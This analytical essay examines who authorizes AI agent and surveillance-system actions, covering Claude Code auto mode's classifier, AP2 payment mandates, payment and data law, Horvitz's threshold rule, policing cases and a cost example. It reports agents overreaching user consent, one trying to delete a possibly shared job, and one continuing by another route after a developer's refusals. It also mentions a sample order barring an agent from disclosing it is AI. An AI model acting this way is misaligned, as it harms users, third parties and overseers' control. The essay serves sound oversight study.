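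Judging whether a user has approved an action can be difficult even for a system built to do it. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to compare the agent's actions with what the user has asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

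The check uses the user's messages as evidence of consent. In a live session, the user may add or correct instructions every few minutes, but a routine may have only its saved prompt, perhaps written months earlier. The check then has less evidence of consent when the agent faces a situation that the prompt does not cover.

Limits on spending and access don't depend on interpreting anyone's wishes. South suggests budgets, restrictions on data, and credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations. If the café's agent can make at most ten payments of £500, the owner can lose at most £5,000 before renewing its authority. But the limit would still allow the agent to pay a false invoice for £420 as well as a real one.

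A cap on operations also helps when a user withdraws permission, because the agent may have passed part of the task to another agent, which can carry on without learning of the withdrawal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, adds that some effects outlast the permission anyway. If an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant and then books at another, the first restaurant still has the address.

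Automated checks let routine actions through and examine the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks actions such as running shell commands and fetching web pages, but the agent can read files and edit those in its project without this check. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

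In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can work longer without interruption, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand.

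Referring an action to a person may not prevent it. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every overreach action to participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking an action avoids this problem but can also stop something the user wants. Salerno and colleagues describe a developer who refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued in another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A refusal, like a goal, is open to interpretation, since it might rule out one command or everything that command was meant to achieve.

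### One purchase or a mandate for later purchases

Online payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for agent purchases, replaces the click with signed records called mandates. The first version supported purchases only when the user was present. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reported that version 0.2 added support for purchases while the user is absent, and that Google had handed the protocol to an industry body.

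AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes between purchases made while the user is present and those made while the user is away. Suppose the café owner asks a shopping agent to buy coffee beans. If the owner is present, the agent fills a basket and the owner approves that exact purchase. If the owner is away, the agent can buy beans within limits the owner signed earlier, such as up to £200 from either of two shops.

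| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One finished purchase and its payment | Limits that a later purchase must meet |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent, with a digital key that the user's mandate names |
| What the shop checks | That the user approved this basket | That the basket meets every limit in the mandate |
| How long the approval lasts | For that purchase | Ideally no longer than the task needs |

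A mandate signed in advance is narrower than the café owner's order to pay regular suppliers. The protocol tries to stop an agent from using one mandate for several different purchases by forbidding the agent to present it again unless the first attempt was rejected. The owner therefore authorizes one purchase with some details left open, rather than every purchase of a certain kind.

The protocol also takes the checking away from the agent, which is a much firmer barrier than a sentence in a text file. The shop and the payment companies must use ordinary code, not an AI model, to test a purchase against the limits. The user must sign on a screen that no AI model controls, so the agent cannot show them one thing and have them sign another.

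But the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the owner asks for "some good beans, not too expensive" and the agent proposes a £200 limit, the owner may accept it without much thought, like a physician who signs an order that software has filled in. The shop's check then proves only that the purchase met the mandate's limits, so £190 of decaffeinated beans would pass if the mandate didn't mention caffeine.

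### How the law treats each kind of approval

In a dispute, the signed mandates can show what the user approved, but AP2 leaves it to others to handle disputes. Payment law was written mainly for people who make payments themselves, set up regular payments or lend someone a card, so it is partly unclear how it applies to agents.

Approval of one finished purchase is the easy case. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorized if the payer consented to it. If the owner approved the basket, the payment is authorized even if the agent recommended bad beans, and any complaint about the beans should go to the shop.

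The same regulations let a payer consent to a series of payments in advance, so British law does not require the payer to approve each payment as it happens. The bank must normally refund any payment outside that consent. A payer can also claim a refund within eight weeks for some payments made through the seller, if the authorization did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This might help someone whose agent spends £190 on what usually costs £60, though the bank could argue that a customer who agreed to a £200 limit should have expected such a charge.

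American law is harsher on people who let others use their cards or accounts. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. For debit cards and consumer bank accounts, Regulation E similarly makes consumers responsible when someone they gave access to exceeds their instructions, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions.

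These American rules refer to a "person", and it is unsettled whether they apply in the same way to software. If they do, a private instruction to an agent may protect its user as little as Martin's $500 limit protected him. A signed mandate should protect the user better, because the shop and the payment companies receive the relevant limits and have to check them. They would struggle to argue that an agent appeared to have authority to spend $5,300 if its mandate set a $500 limit.

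Neither country's rules offer much protection against a mistake that stays within the limits. If the agent pays £420 for coffee that never arrived, the October order probably authorized the payment. If the invoice came from a fraudster, the owner might try to claim under the British rules that require banks to reimburse many customers, including very small businesses, who are tricked into paying fraudsters. But those rules are meant for cases in which a person was deceived, and here the fraudster deceived the agent while the owner was asleep.

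### People who approved nothing

The café owner can let an agent read the café's inbox, but cannot consent on behalf of the people who wrote the emails. An employee may have written to explain an illness, expecting only the owner to read it. Data protection law in Britain and the EU does not always require the employee's consent, because a business can rely on other legal grounds, though the conditions are stricter for health information. The law holds the business responsible for how it uses the email rather than letting the employee decide whether an agent can read it.

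People who deal with an agent directly may be able to refuse, but only if they know it is an agent. A shop that receives an AP2 mandate can see that an agent is buying and can refuse the sale. But under OpenClaw's sample order for social media, the agent must never identify itself as AI in public posts. A customer who replies to the café's post could then spend ten minutes talking to software without having agreed to it.

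An agent may also affect people who have no contact with it. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern these effects, but don't propose an answer. Asking everyone affected is rarely practical, since the user may not know who they are until the agent has acted.

An agent's maker can provide some protection. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic's auto mode is designed to block such actions, and its default rules also restrict changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent did not create. But users can edit these rules or leave auto mode, and the colleague whose job is at risk has no say in either decision.

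## Where should authorization sit?

A café owner can approve each payment an agent proposes, write one order that covers them all, or go through the bank statement at the end of the month. Police forces and hospitals have similar choices. Somebody can authorize or check what a push-driven system does at six points, from choosing its settings to reviewing its records later. People who decide early cover many more cases, but they know much less about each one.

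| Point | What the approver knows | Decisions needed | Errors it can stop | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System settings | Test results, but no actual case | One, and another at each change | A threshold that causes too many false alerts or misses too many targets | Regulators and buyers; the people affected seldom know the settings |
| Programme | The purpose, cost and likely scale | One, plus any renewals | Use for a bad purpose or without legal authority | Voters, campaigners and people who can sue |
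| Watchlist or standing order | Who or what qualifies, and why | One for each entry or class | Entries without a good reason; criteria that are too broad | Auditors; a listed person, if anyone tells them |
| Single alert | The match and the evidence for it | One for each alert | False matches | Usually only colleagues |
| Response | The alert and the situation at hand | One for each proposed action | Stops, treatments or payments that the facts do not justify | The person affected, sometimes on the spot; later, a court |
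| Review afterwards | What happened | As many as the reviewers choose | Repeats of an error, but not the first occurrence | Auditors, courts, and people who learn that the system affected them |

The same person often checks an alert and responds to it, but an organization can separate these jobs. With ShotSpotter, a company employee judges whether a recording sounds like gunfire, and a police officer decides whether to stop somebody.

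The number of decisions depends greatly on where authorization sits. In the Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025, each decision to deploy cameras covered an average of about 15,000 faces and ten alerts.

A good decision at one point rarely corrects a bad one at another. An officer can compare two pictures carefully and still not know that the person in them should never have been on the watchlist. Even when a superintendent approves a well-justified deployment, officers can stop the wrong person, as they did when they stopped Shaun Thompson instead of his brother.

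### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

The alert threshold is one of the system settings. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out how to choose such a threshold for software that helps one person at a computer. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

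Suppose that an action the user wants brings a gain of B, and an action the user does not want brings a loss of L, each compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then on average:

*gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × L*

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is more than zero, which means that p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (L + B) > L, so the software should act when:

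*p > L ÷ (L + B)*

If L is 9 and B is 1, the threshold is 0.9. At that probability, ten actions bring, on average, nine gains of 1 and one loss of 9, which cancel out. Horvitz writes the same rule with four values, one for each combination of acting or not acting and wanted or unwanted. The threshold also changes with the situation. Interrupting a user who is concentrating does more harm, so L and the threshold rise. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, so B rises and the threshold falls.

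Whoever sets L and B authorizes actions in advance. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or choose the thresholds directly. A designer who lowers L from 9 to 4 moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. The designer has then permitted every future action that is between 80% and 90% likely to be wanted, without seeing any of them.

People also make this choice without realizing it. Horvitz points out that when someone picks a threshold directly, it implies values for the gains and losses. For example, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model had sepsis. By Horvitz's rule, flagging those patients is worthwhile on average only if a correct flag does roughly three to seven times as much good as a false one does harm. A hospital can switch the model on without anyone discussing whether a correct flag does that much good.

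The values are also hard to measure. Tang and colleagues compared 13 test collections and studies of proactive systems, and none followed individual users over the long term. They also note that a system that stays silent gets no feedback on whether its help would have been welcome. The estimate of p may be wrong too. If software estimates p at 90% when the true figure is 80%, and L is 9 and B is 1, each such action loses 1 on average.

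Even with perfect figures, the formula does not include who has the right to decide. If an agent is 95% sure that the café owner would accept a good offer for the espresso machine, it passes the test and sells the machine, although nobody permitted it to sell anything. A better offer makes B larger, so the agent can be less sure that the owner would agree and still pass.

Horvitz designed the rule for a user who experiences both the gains and the losses. A police force that uses the same reasoning for street cameras has to put a value on the harm a mistaken stop does to someone else.

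### Adding the option to ask

Horvitz extends the rule to let software ask first. An unnecessary question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action still wastes a little of their time. The rule therefore has two thresholds instead of one. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

Suppose a question imposes a loss of 0.2 on the user, on the same scale as L = 9 and B = 1, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only when p is above about 0.98, because below that the expected loss from a wrong action exceeds the 0.2 lost by asking. The option to ask therefore lowers the threshold for speaking and raises the threshold for acting alone.

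But these figures depend on how users answer. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that an AI model referred to them. If users approve unwanted actions that often, asking is best only when p is between about 0.84 and 0.96. Below 0.84, the software should stay silent, because a careless "yes" could do more harm than the help is worth.

A high cost of asking can, oddly, let the agent act on weaker evidence. If a question would wake the café owner at 3 a.m. and its cost therefore exceeds 0.9, asking is never the best choice, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.98 to 0.9.

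### Silence, asking, assisting and acting

Tang and colleagues avoid some of these results by letting an agent stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. When an invoice arrives with new bank details, the café's agent could wait, ask whether the supplier has changed banks, prepare the payment for the owner to approve, or pay.

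In their model, the agent first rules out any action that its recorded permissions do not cover, however large the expected benefit. It also rules out any action that is too likely to cause severe harm, then chooses the most valuable of the remaining options. An agent without permission to sell the espresso machine can therefore ask about the offer but cannot accept it.

Tang and colleagues also account for the value of waiting. If the invoice isn't due for two weeks, the agent loses almost nothing by waiting until morning, when asking the user would be less disruptive. Horvitz's basic rule compares acting now with not acting, so it can lead the agent to pay at 3 a.m. even when the payment could wait.

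Their model also implies that a question gives an agent useful information only if some possible answer would change what the agent does next. A permission prompt that a user always approves may still record who agreed, but it gives the agent no useful information because the agent could have predicted the answer.

They would divide permission into levels for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to other people and irreversible commitments. Each permission would also have a stated purpose and an end date. This scheme is much more precise than Yan's choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for all spending.

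Somebody still has to decide how much harm counts as severe and how likely it is allowed to be. Choosing these limits authorizes actions in advance, just as choosing L and B does. The record also contains only what the agent's user or organization has permitted. It has no entry for a passer-by or the sender of an email, so the model cannot determine who should decide for them.

### Should legislatures approve whole programmes?

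Several American law professors argue that elected bodies and public agencies should decide whether police may run such programmes. *The Fourth Amendment as Administrative Governance* (Renan, 2016) calls Fourth Amendment law "transactional" because it focuses on a single search of one suspect for one crime. But surveillance is increasingly continuous, and its reach depends on how agencies run it. *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (Fidler, 2018) adds that judges consider only the facts and parties before them, and often can't get important technical details.

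*Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) calls police and surveillance agencies the least regulated part of executive government, since few laws govern them and police departments rarely publish their internal rules. *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, a later chapter by Ponomarenko and Friedman, distinguishes "back-end" accountability, which begins after something has gone wrong, from "front-end" accountability, which gives the public a say in the rules beforehand.

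*Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* (Slobogin, 2023) applies this idea to a case in Baltimore. In May 2020 the city began a six-month trial of planes that photographed it once a second during the day. Each picture covered about 32 square miles and showed people as blurred dots. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts could follow the dots backward and forward in time to find out who had been at the scene. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment because police had no warrant.

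Slobogin thinks the programme was unlawful but that the court gave the wrong reason. A judge can issue a warrant only on evidence about a crime or a suspect. Nobody could have that evidence about everyone in Baltimore before a crime took place, so requiring a warrant would forbid the programme even if the city wanted it.

Slobogin would apply the rules that other government agencies follow. He finds it absurd that American agencies must follow such procedures to set the height of an animal fence, but police can start watching a whole city without them. A legislature would have to authorize a surveillance programme and state its aims. The police would then publish draft rules and take public comments. A court could ask whether the rules had a rational basis and whether officers applied them evenly. The Baltimore programme would have failed these requirements because the city council never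 debated or authorized it, although the mayor, the governor and many local groups supported it.

The main danger is that a majority can vote for the kind of search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The Baltimore court compared the programme to a "general search" because it recorded the innocent along with the suspected. Slobogin replies that the recording did not target anyone. A judge could still require a warrant or court order before police consulted the recording about a particular crime.

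That reply works well for Baltimore, where somebody had to ask for the footage after a crime. It works less well for a live face scan, where the software records a face and compares it with the watchlist almost at once, leaving no later request for a judge to examine. The legislature's rules would therefore have to cover the watchlist as well as the cameras.

Slobogin also argues that evenly applied rules protect people, because a programme that affects everyone will burden some voters with enough influence to end it. This protection is weaker for cameras at crime hotspots. The principles he helped draft for the American Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms, let police concentrate on a group if they have a sound basis for thinking it poses a greater risk. Residents of a few poor districts could then bear most of the scanning, while the voters who approve it bear very little.

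Legislative approval can also be vague. Slobogin acknowledges that most laws on police data say little about what officers may collect or how long they may keep it, and that some programmes have no specific law at all. New Orleans had public rules and council votes, yet officers received Project NOLA's alerts for about two years without reporting them.

Section 702 shows that serious misuse can occur within an approved programme. In *The FISC's Stealth Administrative Law*, Renan (2016) observes that the surveillance court increasingly uses agencies' administrative rules to decide whether a programme is reasonable, and considers this healthy in many respects. But FBI staff ran thousands of improper searches even though Congress had authorized the collection and the court had reviewed the rules every year. Programme approval set the limits, but only checks on individual searches revealed that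 staff were exceeding them.

### Ben Green's case against relying on a human checker

Many laws require a person to review the output of government algorithms as a safeguard. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argues that people usually can't do the checking these policies require. Requiring human review can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. It can also shift blame from the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it to the person reviewing its output.

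Green proposes moving the main decision to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task and produce evidence that any human check it proposes works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

The experiments described earlier give this proposal considerable support. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, so an agency that relied on similar prompts would struggle to show that the prompts made its system safe. One cause is that the people who review such decisions are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through, according to Green's comments on Gmail's spam protection, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

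An institution that reviews a system in advance can't foresee the individual cases in which the system will fail. No committee could have known that San Francisco's plate reader would misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate, but a police officer could have discovered the error by looking at her car. If agencies treat institutional approval as a replacement for this visual check, they lose a quick and effective way to catch such errors.

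Green has a good answer, because his proposal tests human checks instead of abolishing them. Having a person read a number plate would pass the test easily. A physician's signature on a pre-filled order might not, unless the hospital could show that physicians correct orders that are wrong for the patient.

The evidence would have to come from realistic conditions, though. An officer who compares faces accurately in a quiet laboratory may do much worse on a crowded street. An agency might also choose the most favorable study. Green's public review is meant to expose this, but it would work only if outsiders could obtain the data and had time to examine them.

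### The defence of individual approval

Defenders of individual approval start their argument with eighteenth-century general warrants. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to make the old principle against rummaging through people's belongings central to judging digital surveillance, including smart-home data and long-term video of one place. On this view, a search that can turn up anybody is dangerous no matter who approved it, because officials don't need a reason to look at any particular person.

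The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a warrant that named a place but no person. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in May 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant. It ordered Google to produce location data in three steps:

- for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names;
- for a shorter list of phones that officers chose, over two hours and beyond the 150 metres, still without names;
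- for a final list that officers also chose, with names.

Police received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In June 2026 the court held that obtaining the data was a search. It sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which must consider each step.

In a brief to the court, Owsley (2026) argued that the geofence warrant in Chatrie's case was a general warrant because it specified neither a suspect nor a building to search. Chatrie's lawyers argued that Google had to search the records of about 500 million users to find those inside the fence. They compared this search to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them might hold something illegal, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*. One federal appeals court has accepted the general argument and holds all geofence warrants unconstitutional.

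This argument would rule out a lot of useful police work. Just Security points out that it would also seem to prevent police from asking which phones connected to a tower near a murder, or who searched online for a fast-acting poison before a poisoning. Slobogin makes the same objection about surveillance programmes in general. If everyone the software examines must already be under suspicion, no such programme can run, however effective it is.

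Some defenders would accept that result, since the rule exists to forbid general searches. A less drastic reply draws on Justice Jackson, who wrote, joined by Justice Sotomayor, that the later steps in *Chatrie* were unconstitutional because they let officers make choices that belonged to a neutral magistrate. On that reasoning, police could return to the magistrate each time they wanted to narrow the list or learn a name.

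A similar method could work for live cameras if somebody approved each watchlist entry. The approver could be a judge, as under the EU's AI Act, or a police lieutenant, as in New Orleans's draft policy.

Individual approval was also a weak safeguard in *Chatrie*. A magistrate approved the warrant, but a district judge later found that it plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Requiring approval did not keep geofence warrants rare either. Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

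In July 2025 Google moved these location records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. This change to the system gave users protection that magistrates had not, and it covered more people than refusing any single warrant could. But a private company made the decision, and no court or legislature had a say.

### A worked example with 1,000 actions a month

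Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month for a company, such as paying bills and answering customers, and 50 of them are wrong. A person needs three minutes to check an action. The company could require a person's approval before every action, write a standing rule that refers unusual actions to a person, or check a random sample afterwards.

Assume the checker recognizes 60% of the wrong actions, the share of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when they had to approve everything. That may be optimistic, because each person saw only 18 prompts. Assume also that the standing rule refers 100 actions to the checker, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

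| | Approve every action | Standing rule with limits | Sample afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions checked | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Time spent | 50 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Wrong actions stopped | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Wrong actions found afterwards | 0 | 0 | About 3 |

Requiring approval for every action stops the most errors, but the last few are expensive to stop. If the checker's time costs £20 an hour, each check costs £1. The standing rule stops 18 wrong actions for £100, or less than £6 each. Checking the other 900 actions stops 12 more for £900, or £75 each, which is worth paying only if a typical wrong action among those 900 does more than £75 of damage. If the checker also refuses 2% of the correct actions, requiring approval for everything would block 19 of them a month, which weakens the case for it.

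These results depend on how accurate the rule is. If its limits picked out risky actions no better than chance, the 100 referred actions would include only five wrong ones, and the checker would stop three of them. The company would then pay £33 for each error stopped, the same as if it checked everything.

Sampling stops no errors in the month the table covers, but it can prevent later ones. Suppose half of the 50 errors have the same cause, such as an invoice format that the agent misreads. With a sample of 100, the reviewer has nearly an 80% chance of recognizing at least one of those 25 errors. If the company then fixes the cause, it avoids 25 errors the next month, more than the standing rule stops.

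A sample is poor protection against a single disaster. If one action in the 1,000 would ruin the company, the reviewer has only a 10% chance of seeing it, and by then it has already happened. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Even if a perfect reviewer found five errors in 100 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The company could combine the standing rule with a sample, which would take ten hours a month, a fifth of the time that approving everything takes. It would do best to sample mainly from the 900 actions that nobody checked beforehand, because those would show what the rule is missing.

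### Which features favour which point?

**Reversibility** is a reason to review an action afterwards, as long as somebody does so while it can still be undone. A bank may be able to recover a payment the next day but not a month later. Some actions that seem harmless have permanent effects on other people. An agent that reads an employee's email about an illness changes nothing in the inbox, but nobody can make that information private again. Reading may therefore need stricter permission than its place at the bottom of Tang and colleagues' scale suggests.

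**Severity** favours having a person approve each response, because that person can notice facts that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. For example, a physician who examines a patient after a sepsis alert may find heart failure. But if the approver lacks the time or information to check properly, the organization can reduce the possible damage with a firm limit, such as a maximum payment or a ban on certain drugs.

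When an action is too **urgent** to approve in the moment, people have to authorize it in advance through the system's settings or a standing order. Nobody has time to approve a defibrillator's shock, so patients depend on well-chosen settings, as the MADIT-RIT trial showed. In less extreme emergencies, a person can act first and request authorization soon afterwards. The EU's AI Act allows police to do this if they make the request within 24 hours. Organizations should first check whether the urgency is real. Someone on a police watchlist who walks past a camera will be gone within a minute, but the police could have decided days earlier whether that person belonged on the list.

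High **volume** is also a reason to decide earlier, because people who approve many similar requests tend to do so out of habit. But grouping cases can hide their number without limiting it, as the FBI's batch jobs did. A standing authorization must limit both the number and kind of actions it covers, so that somebody has to renew it once that number is reached.

The best reason to have someone other than the user approve the programme is that it affects people who never agreed to it. A passer-by cannot reasonably avoid every street camera, but an elected body can at least weigh the interests of people who gain nothing from the system. That body still can't correct a mistake about one of them, so they also need a way to challenge the response.

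These features can favor different authorizers. A live camera search for a kidnapper is urgent, but a wrong stop may have severe consequences, and thousands of people in the crowd have not agreed to the search. A legislature could decide whether police may conduct such searches at all, a judge could approve a search for this kidnapper in a specific area, and an officer could compare the faces before stopping anyone. If the officer still stops the wrong person, the police would have to tell that person about the alert, because he or she might otherwise never know there was a decision to challenge.
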